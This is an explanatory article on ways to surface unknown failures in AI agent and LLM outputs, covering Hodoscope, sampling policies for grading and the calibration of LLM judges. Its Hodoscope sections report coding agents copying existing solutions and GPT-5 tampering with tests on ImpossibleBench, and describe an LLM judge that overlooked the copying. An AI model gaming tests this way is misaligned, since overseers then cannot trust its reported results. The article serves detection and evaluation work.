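A team can't learn from a ranking of models how the best one fails. If the team already knows what can go wrong, it can search for an error message or ask an LLM judge to look for invented citations. To find a failure that nobody has thought of, someone has to come across an example and recognise it, ideally after reading very few outputs.

LLM judges can overlook such failures even when shown them. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a coding agent that took a ready-made solution instead of writing its own. When the researchers showed this action to Claude Opus 4.6, it rated the action as a routine step, and it flagged the action only after they had explained the trick.

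### Rank to first failure

The rank to first failure is the position of the first confirmed failure when reviewers read outputs in the order a selection method lists them. If the first three outputs are fine and the fourth is a failure, the rank is 4.

In random order, with *N* outputs of which *m* are failures, the average rank is

(*N* + 1) / (*m* + 1)

This is because the *m* failures divide the other *N* − *m* outputs into *m* + 1 stretches of equal average length. In the example pool of 1,000 outputs, 70 are bad, so the first bad one comes at about rank 14 on average. But a team that already knows about every problem except kind D is looking for one of only 16 outputs, and the first of those comes at about rank 59 on average, well beyond a budget of 40.

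The measure leaves out everything after the first failure, including how many other kinds of failure appear. It also assumes the reviewer recognises the failure on sight, but Claude Opus 4.6 did not.

### How Hodoscope orders actions

Hodoscope is software for finding unknown misbehaviour in the records of AI agents. It selects single actions instead of whole runs. An action is one use of a tool, such as a command, and its result. Hodoscope needs at least two groups of runs to compare, such as different models on the same tasks or one model under different conditions. The idea is that an agent that has found a way to cheat will do things that agents in the other groups don't do.

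1. A program splits every run into actions.
2. An LLM summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. It leaves out the names of files and libraries, so a summary might read "Searched the codebase for a function definition".
3. The program computes an embedding of each summary, then uses an algorithm called t-SNE to place the actions on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together.
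4. For each group, it estimates how densely the actions cover each part of the map. It does this by putting a small bell-shaped hump on every action and averaging the humps.
5. It subtracts the average density of the other groups. For group *g* out of *K* groups, the density gap at point *p* is

Δ_g(*p*) = *f*_g(*p*) − (1 / (*K* − 1)) Σ *f*_h(*p*), summed over the other groups *h*

6. It picks actions from group *g* one at a time, each time taking the action *i* with the highest score:

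score(*i*) = *w*(Δ_g(*x*ᵢ)) × min over *j* in *S* of ‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖

Here *x*ᵢ is the action's position on the map and *S* is the set of actions already picked. The function *w* assigns a weight of 1 to the largest positive gap, 0.1 to a gap of zero, and 0 to the most negative gap, and interpolates linearly between them. The first pick is the action with the highest weight, since there is no earlier pick to measure a distance from.

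Suppose there are three models, and the team is reviewing model A. The map in this example is a line, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| A's action | Position | Density: A | Density: B | Density: C | Gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a file | 0 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.36 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Runs the tests | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Copies a solution | 6 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 |
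| Copies another solution | 6.5 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| Writes a progress note | 9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Mistypes a command | 16 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.10 |

The first pick is the copied solution at 6, so the rank to first failure is 1. The other copied solution then scores 0.91 × 0.5 = 0.46, because it is close to the first. The mistyped command scores 0.10 × 10 = 1.0. The progress note scores 0.46 × 3 = 1.38 and becomes the second pick, although it is harmless.

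Farthest-first picking, which uses distance alone, would do worse here. Starting from the file at 0, it picks the mistyped command, then the progress note, and then a copied solution at rank 4.

Reviewers can follow the list, but they can also open the map in a browser and click on actions to read them. Red marks the regions where a group is over-represented.

### Results on three test sets

Zhong and colleagues tested Hodoscope on coding agents. They used it to compare MiniMax-M2.5 with 14 other models on Commit0, where agents rewrite code that the benchmark's designers removed from software projects. They also compared iQuest-Coder with four other models on SWE-bench, where agents fix reported bugs. In both cases the failure was copying an existing solution. The third test compared GPT-5's actions on ImpossibleBench tasks that no honest solution can pass with its actions on the original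 tasks, and the failure was tampering with the tests.

Fixed rules determined which actions counted as failures. Failures made up 17.3% of the reviewed group's actions on Commit0, 1.1% on ImpossibleBench and 3.3% on SWE-bench. The table gives the average rank of the first failure over ten trials, each using a random half of the actions.

| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
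|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Distance alone | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With older, weaker models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope reached a failure 6 to 23 times sooner than random sampling. The ranks for random sampling are close to the formula's predictions of 6, 88 and 30.

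Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. Without the comparison, the program favours actions from the most crowded parts of the group's own map, which worked almost as well on the other two test sets. The ImpossibleBench result without comparison also varied widely, with an average of 62 and a standard deviation of 72. So the evidence for the tool's central idea comes mostly from one test set, although failures were rarest in that set.

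Selecting by distance alone did worse than random sampling on all three. (The study's text mentions only two, but its table shows all three.) This method favours isolated actions, which are usually harmless oddities. An agent that has found a way to cheat tends to use it repeatedly, so those actions are close together.

HDBSCAN, the density-based clustering algorithm, had a similar weakness. Zhong and colleagues ran it on the other groups' actions, then ranked the reviewed group's actions by how poorly they fitted the resulting clusters. This finds actions that are unusual for the other groups but can't distinguish those the reviewed group took once from those it took repeatedly. HDBSCAN did worse than Hodoscope even though Zhong and colleagues chose its minimum cluster size for each test set using the correct answers, which a real team would not have.

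Summaries mattered most on SWE-bench, where leaving them out moved the first failure from rank 3 to rank 31. The raw text of an action is full of names from the project the agent is working on, so without summaries, actions probably cluster by project, just as ordinary outputs cluster by topic. Summarising takes one LLM call per action, and the whole process cost about $35 for the 11,855 SWE-bench actions. Cheaper models would probably be good enough, since GPT-4o-mini and an older embedding model gave similar ranks.

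The ranks count only actions from the group that contained the failure. On Commit0, a reviewer who didn't know which of the 15 models to suspect might read the top action from each, and so read up to 15 actions instead of one. The same is true of random sampling, so the comparison between methods is still fair, but the absolute numbers understate how much a reviewer would have to read.

Commit0 provides the best evidence that the tool can reveal something new, because nobody had reported the problem before. After the benchmark's maintainers fixed it, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models each lost about 12.5 percentage points. Each of the three investigations took Zhong and colleagues less than ten minutes and at most 12 actions. However, they did all the reviewing themselves, and two of them had helped to create ImpossibleBench. Other reviewers might take longer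 to recognise a failure.

A named failure can then be added to an LLM judge's instructions. Zhong and colleagues added six examples from ImpossibleBench to a judge's prompt and measured how often it rated a cheating run as more suspicious than an honest one. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 62% to 68%. With the much stronger GPT-5.4-mini, it fell from 97% to 93%, perhaps because the examples made the judge less sensitive to other kinds of cheating.

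### What Hodoscope can miss

A failure that every group shares produces no density gap. If models B and C in the example copied solutions as often as A did, the gap for those actions would be zero and their weight would drop to 0.10. The progress note would be picked first, and the first copied solution would drop from rank 1 to rank 4 out of six.

The team therefore needs to choose a comparison group that lacks the failure without knowing what the failure is. Outputs from an older model or the previous version of a prompt are a sensible choice, because changes often introduce new failures. The two groups should also come from similar tasks. If one version of a support agent handled more refund requests than the other, refunds would look distinctive even if nothing had gone wrong.

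Distinctive actions are mostly harmless. Hodoscope's first 20 picks included an average of 5.6 confirmed failures on Commit0, 1.2 on ImpossibleBench and 1.3 on SWE-bench. Random sampling found 3.3, 0.2 and 0.7 respectively. The rules for confirming failures counted only clear-cut cases, so the true numbers may be higher.

A failure that happens in only one or two runs may not form a visible cluster on the map. Reviewing a few random or isolated outputs may be more useful for finding such failures, although distance alone is a poor way to order the whole review.

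### Testing inputs far from those that passed

Adaptive random testing, an older technique from software engineering, assumes that inputs that cause failures lie close together, so if one input works, the next test should be away from it. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (Yoon, Feldt and Yoo, 2025) applies the technique to prompt templates, which are fixed instructions with blanks for each user's details.

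At each step, the program draws some random candidates from a pool of inputs and, as in farthest-first picking, runs the one farthest from all earlier tests. Yoon and colleagues also tried measuring distance only to tests that had passed, meaning the model answered correctly in at least half of several attempts. The search can then stay near a failure and find similar ones, which can help a developer see what is wrong. In one of their examples, a model classifying descriptions of companies twice mistook a company for a building because the text listed locations.

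They compared several distances, including normalised compression distance:

NCD(*x*, *y*) = (*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))) / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

where *C* is the size of a text after compression and *xy* is the two texts joined together. If *x* compresses to 100 bytes, *y* to 120 and the joined text to 130, the distance is 30/120 = 0.25. Two texts with little in common might compress to 210 bytes together, which gives 0.92.

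The test covered 46 templates with known correct answers. The score, which runs from 0 to 100, measures how early failures appear in the testing order, and random order scores about 50. Compression distance raised the score by 7.24% on average, or about 3.6 points. It beat random order on 29 templates and did worse on 17. The largest gain was 34.3 points, on a task about following directions, and the largest loss was 14.3 points, on a logic task. Measuring distance only to passed tests added another 0.96% on average.

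Ordering outputs by distance between embeddings gave no significant improvement over random order. On a task about counting objects, it scored 26.1, against 50.6 for random order. Hodoscope also had poor results with distance alone. These results suggest that a team shouldn't expect to find failures sooner just by spreading its picks across an embedding map.

If adaptive random testing measures distance only to tests that passed, it also needs verdicts on earlier tests before it can choose the next one. A program supplied the verdicts here, but for open-ended writing, a reviewer would have to judge each output before seeing the next.

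### Choosing which agent runs to read

Simple rules can also pick out runs worth reading. *Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) applied such rules to runs from a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and shop customers. The rules need no LLM and look for signs of trouble or success, such as a user rephrasing a request, a tool call failing, an agent repeating itself or a user saying thank you. Three annotators read 100 runs from each selection method without knowing which method had chosen each run. They marked a run as informative if it gave a developer at least one plausible idea for improving the agent.

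| Selection | Informative: all runs | Informative: failed runs | Informative: successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 76% | 41% |
| At least 10 user messages | 74% | 84% | 50% |
| Signals | 82% | 96% | 67% |

The signals did better than random sampling even among successful runs, so they weren't just finding more failed tasks. Their overall advantage over selecting long conversations was not statistically significant, and the annotators agreed only moderately on what was informative.

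The study is useful because people read the runs, but it did not test whether the signals reveal new kinds of failure. Problems with tool use made up 57% to 60% of the informative runs under all three methods, and problems with the conversation made up most of the rest. The signals seem to have found more examples of the same broad problems. They also miss runs in which the agent is fluent and the tools work but the answer is wrong.

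Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recommend looking for unexpected results. For example, an agent may succeed in suspiciously few steps, possibly because it found a shortcut, or a model may solve hard tasks but fail easy ones. They also suggest reading runs of different lengths and runs that came close to a limit on messages or steps. Choosing outputs in these ways takes little effort, but Husain and Shankar warn that an extreme value, such as a very slow response, may be unrelated to quality.

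Other tools organise the records to help people choose which ones to review. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) clusters individual steps and lets the user see central, outlying and varied examples from each cluster. Dar reports that even plain k-means clusters tend to be useful for debugging agents, but did not compare the tool with random sampling.

*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) uses LLMs to read a sample of runs and suggest patterns, then tests each pattern on the whole collection. In one report, 94 of the 112 wrong answers that involved running Python code came from programs that ran without errors but used the wrong mathematical model, so no error message would have led a reviewer to them. When experts used the reports to modify an agent, its score rose by 30.4 percentage points, compared with 16.2 for the best alternative system. This is good evidence that such reports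 help people fix agents, although people see only the patterns that the LLMs noticed.

A single run can also be too long to read. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) examined a run in which an agent and its helpers generated almost 13 million tokens while writing a research paper. Their tool divides the run into labelled phases on a timeline, with links to the original text. The timeline showed that the agent had spent little time developing hypotheses, which might not have been obvious from the finished paper. LLMs supply many of the labels, so reviewers need to check them against the text.

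*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find the decisions that a user would want to check. The researchers hid the user's later feedback in 100 real coding sessions and asked eight models to find the decision that mattered and the evidence for it. Grouping each request with the agent's actions and reply helped all eight models find the evidence. Even so, the best models found relevant evidence in only 61% of sessions, so a reviewer who read only the passages they selected would often miss the relevant evidence.

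Once a failure has a name, finding more examples is much easier. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used *TraceDance* to search 252,557 agent sessions for behaviours that users had described in words. A program found candidates and a small LLM checked them. Two human annotators then reviewed a sample of 100 of the resulting examples, and both confirmed the behaviour in 84 of them.

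## Choosing outputs to grade when fitting an automatic judge

Once a team knows which failures matter, it usually wants to catch them automatically, using something like a short program or a prompt for an LLM judge. The team often has several candidates and keeps those whose verdicts best match a few dozen human grades, so the choice of outputs to grade can determine which candidates it keeps.

Suppose we test two judges on the example pool of 1,000 outputs. Judge X catches all 54 bad outputs of kinds A, B and C but none of the 16 of kind D. Judge Y catches all 16 of kind D but only half of the other 54. Both wrongly fail the same share of good outputs.

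| Outputs graded | Bad outputs among them | Caught by X | Caught by Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole pool | 70 | 77% | 61% |
| Ten of each kind | 11.7 on average | 32% | 84% |

If people grade ten outputs of each kind, Y will almost certainly look better than X, although X catches more of the pool's bad outputs. Y may be the right choice if kind D does the most harm, but the team should choose it deliberately. A random sample of 40 outputs favours neither judge, but it contains too few bad outputs to tell them apart reliably.

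### How EvalGen uses a few grades

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool that uses a person's grades to choose automatic checks. The user chooses criteria, with suggestions from GPT-4. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as Python functions or as prompts for an LLM judge. While EvalGen runs the candidates on all the outputs, the user marks a few outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches these grades, as long as it doesn't fail too many good outputs.

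Each grade applies to the whole output, so a bad grade doesn't show which criterion the output broke. If only two of eight bad outputs are too long, a perfect length check catches just 25% of the bad outputs. If none of the graded outputs is too long, a working length check scores the same against the grades as one that passes everything.

### The suspicion score and the four policies

EvalGen uses the candidate checks to decide which outputs the user should grade. It tracks each check's pass rate, which is the share of outputs that pass it. Failing a check that nearly everything passes is a stronger sign of trouble than failing one that nearly everything fails. An output's suspicion score should therefore add up the pass rates of the checks it failed:

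*σ*(*e*) = Σ pass rate(*f*) × (1 − *f*(*e*)), summed over the checks *f*

where *f*(*e*) is 1 if output *e* passes and 0 if it fails. But the printed formula has *f*(*e*) in place of 1 − *f*(*e*), so it adds up the checks that the output passed. The accompanying text describes the opposite, since it explains a score of 0 as meaning that no check failed the output. Shankar and colleagues left both the formula and the explanation unchanged in the published conference version. The text must be right, because the score is supposed to be high for outputs that are probably bad.

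Suppose there are three checks, with pass rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1.

| Output | Score as described | Score as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Passes all three | 0 | 1.6 |
| Fails only the 0.1 check | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Fails only the 0.9 check | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Fails all three | 1.6 | 0 |

The two scores always add up to 1.6, so the printed formula exactly reverses the ranking.

Shankar and colleagues considered four policies for choosing the next output to grade:

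- Random: every output has the same chance.
- Highest: take the most suspicious output.
- Lowest: take the least suspicious output.
- Alternating: switch between the highest and lowest scores, to get both bad and good outputs.

If the software followed the printed formula, the highest and lowest policies would be swapped, and the alternating policy would differ only in which end it started from. Shankar and colleagues did not include a policy of picking middle scores, which a search for uncertain cases might use, because outputs with low scores can still vary widely in quality.

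The score can reflect only faults that some candidate check detects. An output with any other fault may score 0, and the highest policy would then leave it until last. The alternating policy might show it to the user, but only by luck, because many good outputs also score 0. The score also depends on how many candidates test for the same fault, so an output that fails ten versions of one check looks more suspicious than one that fails two versions of a more important check.

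### Coverage, false failure rate and alignment

EvalGen measures how well a set of checks matches the user's grades. The set fails an output if any check in it does.

Coverage = bad outputs that the set fails / all bad outputs

False failure rate = good outputs that the set fails / all good outputs

Alignment is the harmonic mean of coverage and 1 minus the false failure rate:

Alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) / (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

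A judge that passes everything has an alignment of 0, despite its 93% agreement with reviewers on the example pool.

One of the two test tasks was to write descriptions of 100 Amazon products. Two of the researchers graded all 100 and found 49 of them bad. EvalGen's checks had a coverage of 0.73 and a false failure rate of 0.39, which gives

2 × 0.73 × 0.61 / (0.73 + 0.61) = 0.8906 / 1.34 = 0.6646

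This matches the reported alignment of 66.46%. The checks caught 36 of the 49 bad descriptions and wrongly failed 20 of the 51 good ones, so more than a third of the descriptions they failed were good.

The published version calls alignment the F1 score, but F1 combines coverage with the share of failed outputs that are bad. That share is 64% here, so F1 is 69%. Alignment and F1 differ much more when bad outputs are rare.

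SPADE, an earlier system that writes its criteria without human help, had the same false failure rate on this task but a coverage of only 0.49. SPADE had access to all 100 grades, while EvalGen had 16, so EvalGen's advantage probably came from its criteria, which the researchers had chosen. It is not evidence for any way of choosing outputs to grade.

### The test of the four policies

To compare the policies, Shankar and colleagues ran ten trials of each with 16 graded outputs per trial, keeping the candidate checks fixed. They used the 100 product descriptions and 84 summaries of doctor-patient conversations, 27 of which were bad. They then measured the alignment of the chosen checks over the whole pool.

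With random sampling, alignment varied widely from trial to trial, and Shankar and colleagues report that the other three policies consistently did better. The alternating policy, which they used in their study with nine practitioners, did not consistently beat the other two, and they don't claim it is the best.

The other three policies show no spread because they are deterministic, so the lack of spread isn't evidence that they are reliable. With the same pool and the same checks, they choose the same 16 outputs in every trial, which leaves only two results for each policy, one per pool. A fairer test would change the pool between trials, as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues did. It would also generate new candidate checks, since GPT-4 might write better or worse ones another time.

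Bad outputs were common in both pools, so even a random sample of 16 would contain five to eight of them on average. In the example pool, where 7% of outputs are bad, a random sample of 16 would contain no bad outputs 31% of the time, and the grades would give no information about coverage. Looking for suspicious outputs should help more in such a pool, if the checks can detect the faults.

### Reviewing the outputs a judge is least sure about

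Another common policy is to send people the outputs on which the judge is least confident. The idea comes from active learning, in which a model in training helps choose the examples that people label. *DALL* (2026), for instance, describes a labelling system that prioritises items with low model confidence and strong disagreement between its labelling rules.

Low confidence can also help a team decide what to leave to the machine. *Semi-Automated Data Labeling* (Desmond, Duesterwald and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which a model learns from a person's labels. At regular checkpoints, the person sees how often the model agrees with them and may let it label the rest. A related demonstration, *AI Assisted Data Labeling*, combined such checkpoints with active learning. But if active learning has picked unusually hard items, agreement on them may be a poor guide to agreement on the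 rest. Items the model is uncertain about may also be harder for people to label, as *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2021) points out.

The policy's blind spot, as with vote-k's second stage, is the confident error. Nobody reviews it, so the judge's instructions never get corrected.

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) shows how misleading a judge's stated confidence can be. In one experiment, the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-terra read descriptions of 500 weighted three-sided dice and predicted how they would land. When the description gave no information about the weighting, the model's confidence averaged 91 out of 100 and its error averaged 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 2. When the description was highly informative, its confidence averaged 15 and its error 0.007. Reviewing the least confident predictions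 did no better than reviewing random ones.

Lail's other experiment used 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The model predicted how their answers would split. Lail revealed between 0 and 10 of the human labels for each pair, then used different rules to choose 10% of the pairs for further labelling. The table shows how much the new labels reduced the total error.

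| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Total uncertainty | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Total uncertainty did badly because it combines real disagreement among people, which more labels won't change, with uncertainty in the judge's estimate of what people think, which more labels can reduce. Suppose a judge predicts that people will split evenly on each of two outputs, and its prediction counts as much as five human labels, about what Lail estimated in this experiment. One output has no human labels, and the other has ten, split five to five. Total uncertainty is the same for both, but one more "good" label would move the estimate from 50% to 58% for the unlabelled output and only to 53% for the other.

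Estimated ignorance takes this difference into account, but it was not clearly better than choosing the pairs with the fewest labels. The version Lail had planned to test removed 12.7 units of error, and its advantage over total uncertainty could have been due to chance. A team starting a review has no labels, so choosing the outputs with the fewest labels would be the same as choosing at random.

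A much larger comparison also found little benefit from careful selection. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) used 18 models to label texts for 37 social science tasks, such as detecting hate speech, and tested whether the labels led to the right statistical conclusions. The researchers compared three ways of choosing 25 to 1,000 texts for people to label: at random, by the models' lowest stated confidence, and by a program that learned to predict the models' errors. The choice of method mattered much less than how the researchers used the labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) tested four active-learning strategies for training hate-speech detectors, and none reliably beat random sampling. Neither study fitted a judge of model outputs, but both give reason to doubt that choosing uncertain cases will help much.

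### Reviewing the outputs on which judges disagree

A team can also run two judges, or one judge twice, and review the outputs on which the verdicts differ. EvalLM, a tool for comparing prompts, shows users such cases so they can look for faulty evaluations (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024). This can reveal errors that a judge made with full confidence but, as with disagreement between models, it can't reveal errors that both verdicts share.

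*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of language models for finance, shows how often two judges can make the same error. DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 marked the same 3,000 responses and disagreed on 252. One of the researchers labelled all 252, plus 252 on which the judges agreed, without seeing either verdict. With the two groups weighted by their frequency in the full set, DeepSeek's verdicts matched the researcher's labels on 91.4% of responses and Claude's on 90.0%.

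These figures imply that DeepSeek made about 260 errors in the 3,000 responses, and that Claude made the same error in roughly 60% of those cases. A review of the disagreements alone would have missed all of these shared errors and given no estimate of how common they were. The estimate is rough because it depends on about 14 shared errors among the 252 sampled responses on which the two models agreed.

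Some projects skip this step. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) used three LLMs to check the labels in existing datasets. The researchers kept the items on which the LLMs' answer matched the original label and had a person review a sample of the others. If the LLMs made the same mistake as the original label, it would have stayed in the data.

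### How many good and bad outputs to label

A judge can make two kinds of mistake, and each requires its own labels. Only bad outputs show how many failures the judge misses, and only good outputs show how many it wrongly fails. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out how to divide a fixed number of labels between the two. Their aim is the most precise estimate of the pool's true pass rate after correcting for the judge's mistakes. For a judge that makes few mistakes, the best ratio is approximately

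bad / good = (share the judge fails / share it passes) × √(miss rate / false failure rate)

where the miss rate is 1 minus coverage. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten bad and ten good outputs to get rough values for the two error rates.

Suppose a judge misses 30% of the bad outputs in the example pool and wrongly fails 10% of the good ones. It then passes about 86% of the pool. For a sample of 200, the formula gives 45 bad outputs and 155 good ones, whereas a random sample would contain only 14 bad ones. Even for the pilot, people would have to review about 140 randomly chosen outputs to find ten bad ones.

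People need to label outputs the judge passed as well as outputs it failed, and the team has to weight the two groups, as in the finance study. If people label only the failed outputs, every bad output they find is one the judge caught, so the judge's miss rate will appear to be zero.

The choice of outputs within each group also matters. Lee and colleagues' correction works even if the labelled set and the pool have different shares of bad outputs, but it requires the judge's two error rates to be the same in both. Judge X doesn't meet this requirement when people grade ten outputs of each kind, because its coverage is 32% in that sample and 77% in the pool.

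### Checking the judge on outputs that did not help to fit it

A judge usually scores higher on the outputs used to choose it than on new ones. Suppose a team writes ten judge prompts that are each right 80% of the time, tests them on the same 16 graded outputs and keeps the best. If the prompts' mistakes are independent, the chosen prompt will score 94% on average through luck, but it will still be right only 80% of the time on new outputs. Real prompts tend to make similar mistakes, which narrows the gap, but repeatedly rewriting a prompt until it matches the grades widens it again.

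EvalGen's policy experiment has a mild form of this problem. Shankar and colleagues measured alignment on pools that included the 16 outputs used to choose which checks to keep. Those outputs made up 16% of one pool and 19% of the other.

People fitting a judge should set aside some human-labelled outputs and use them only for checking it. They can choose the fitting set for its variety or its difficult cases, but the checking set should be a random sample, or one with known inclusion probabilities, so that it can be used to estimate how well the judge does on the whole pool. Outputs for the same input should all go in the same set, because a judge fitted to one may do unusually well on the others.

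The two uses can easily overlap. *Dr-CiK* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, rewrote its judge prompts until the judges were at least as strict as the majority of human reviewers on a calibration set. Outputs used to decide when to stop rewriting have helped to fit the judge, even if none of them appears in the prompt.

Keeping the fitting and validation sets separate requires more labels. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) draws both sets from one labelling budget, so a more complicated panel of judges is worthwhile only if there are enough labels for both. At a failure rate of 7%, a random validation set of 100 outputs would contain only about seven bad ones. If the judge caught five of the seven, the true share of bad outputs it catches could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 96%.

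Labels may be more useful for correcting the judges than for picking the best one. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, compared keeping only the most accurate judges with keeping the whole panel and using labelled data to adjust for each judge's tendencies. The full panel did better on all four benchmarks. Even a judge that is wrong more often than right can help if its errors are predictable, since the adjustment can reverse its verdicts. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, using human labels to pick the best of 18 models reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion by only about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

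If a team reads the judge's mistakes on the checking set and rewrites the prompt to fix them, those outputs become part of the fitting set, and the next check requires new ones.

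## How the outputs people see shape the criteria they write

People often work out what they want while grading, which makes it harder to fit a judge to their grades. Shankar and colleagues observed this in their user study of EvalGen and named it criteria drift. So whoever chooses the outputs for review also influences the standards that people then apply to the rest of the pool.

### Nine practitioners and 100 tweets

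Shankar and colleagues recruited nine people who had built LLM products, including software engineers, machine-learning scientists and startup executives. The pool contained 100 outputs, each from a different tweet. GPT-3.5-Turbo had extracted up to three well-known names from each tweet, such as people or companies, and written a sentence describing each name. Its prompt included an instruction not to extract hashtags. Participants had up to 40 minutes to build a set of automatic checks while thinking aloud. They could change the task, and one switched to sentiment analysis.

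All nine participants first skimmed the table of outputs. Six then asked GPT-4 to suggest criteria, and a seventh wrote a criterion before asking. The other two graded five to ten outputs first, and one of them said grading had brought up rules that weren't in the prompt. A participant who had started with criteria regretted it, and said the tool should make everyone look at "at least 20 examples first".

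Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across a new type of bad output. EvalGen made this awkward because they had to finish the current round and start again.

The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two had a criterion that the extracted names must be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output with an exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most names be proper nouns. One of the two also admitted giving bad grades to outputs that didn't seem bad, just to be consistent with earlier grades.

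People who read the same pool still set different standards. When a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant didn't want the model to extract Nike at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the hash sign.

The study shows that criteria can change within 40 minutes, even among people experienced in building LLM products. How common this is remains unclear, because with five people out of nine, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 86%, and the participants had volunteered because they were interested in the problem of checking automatic evaluators. All nine used suggestions from GPT-4, so some of their changes may just have corrected its wording. Nobody spent the same 40 minutes thinking about criteria without grading, or graded outputs from a second task, so the study can't show how much of the change came from these particular outputs. It also didn't test whether the revised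 criteria were better than the originals.

### Criteria written before and after reading

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked people to write criteria from a prompt alone, then add to or refine them after reading outputs. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users who had received help from a dietitian or a tutor. Five LLMs did the same exercise.

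Each subject area had three scenarios, such as advising someone with Crohn's disease or giving a student a hint in algebra. For each scenario, people spent about 10 minutes on the prompt and about 15 minutes on three outputs, one each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The table shows the average number of criteria per person or model, summed across all themes and scenarios. The "after" columns count only new or revised criteria.

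| Group | Nutrition: before | Nutrition: after | Maths: before | Maths: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 22.4 | 25.6 | 14.4 | 17.4 |
| Lay users | 19.2 | 14.0 | 13.4 | 14.4 |
| LLMs | 27.2 | 23.4 | 25.8 | 17.6 |

After seeing three outputs per scenario, the experts wrote or revised more criteria than they had produced from the prompts. But the interviewers asked for changes and allowed more time for the second stage. No group went through the second stage without outputs, so the experts might have written some of the new criteria anyway.

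The subjects of the criteria also changed. Before reading the outputs, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether the answer was easy to understand. Afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2 each. Neither group of experts wrote any criteria about visual formatting before seeing the outputs. Afterwards the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 each and the teachers 1.8.

People wrote many of the new criteria in response to errors and omissions in the outputs. One dietitian added a rule against the paleo diet and carb cycling after an output recommended diets she considered potentially harmful. Another required the answer to call a cereal's sugar content "high" rather than "likely high" if it exceeded 20% of the recommended daily amount. Lay users asked for missing information, such as a calorie threshold. The LLMs did not add criteria of this kind.

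Other new criteria were based on something good in an output. After reading an output that began by calling a cereal a poor choice, a dietitian required answers to say right away whether a product was a good choice. Experts asked for bulleted lists and encouragement after seeing outputs that contained them. The LLMs did this too. One added a criterion about a cereal's sugar only after an output had mentioned it, although a dietitian had asked for this information before reading any outputs. As a result, the criteria from all three groups became more alike. This agreement is weak evidence that the criteria are right, because everyone had just read the same three outputs.

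### When the idea behind a label changes

Researchers had noticed something similar in people labelling training data. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) used the term "concept evolution" for changes in a person's idea of what a label means. Someone labelling pictures of cats, for example, has to decide at some point whether a lion counts.

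In *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, Amershi (2016) reports that nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, each expert gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times and changed about 37 labels. That alone doesn't show that their ideas had changed, because people are often inconsistent. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) found that people contradicted themselves about 25% of the time when they repeated language-labelling tasks.

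The direction of the changes is more informative. If people only make random slips, about as many labels should change from yes to no as from no to yes. With *b* changes in one direction and *c* in the other, a standard test calculates

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

Suppose a reviewer grades the same outputs twice and changes 36 grades. A statistical test can compare the number of changes in each direction. If 20 grades go from good to bad and 16 from bad to good, the test statistic is 0.4, and the difference could easily be due to chance. If the split is 30 and 6, the statistic is 16, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. By a test of this type, six of the nine experts had changed their labels significantly. The test can miss a change in how a reviewer defines "good" if it moves equal numbers of grades in each direction.

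The pages were the same both times, so a change of sample can't explain the result. People's standards may therefore shift even if nobody adds new outputs.

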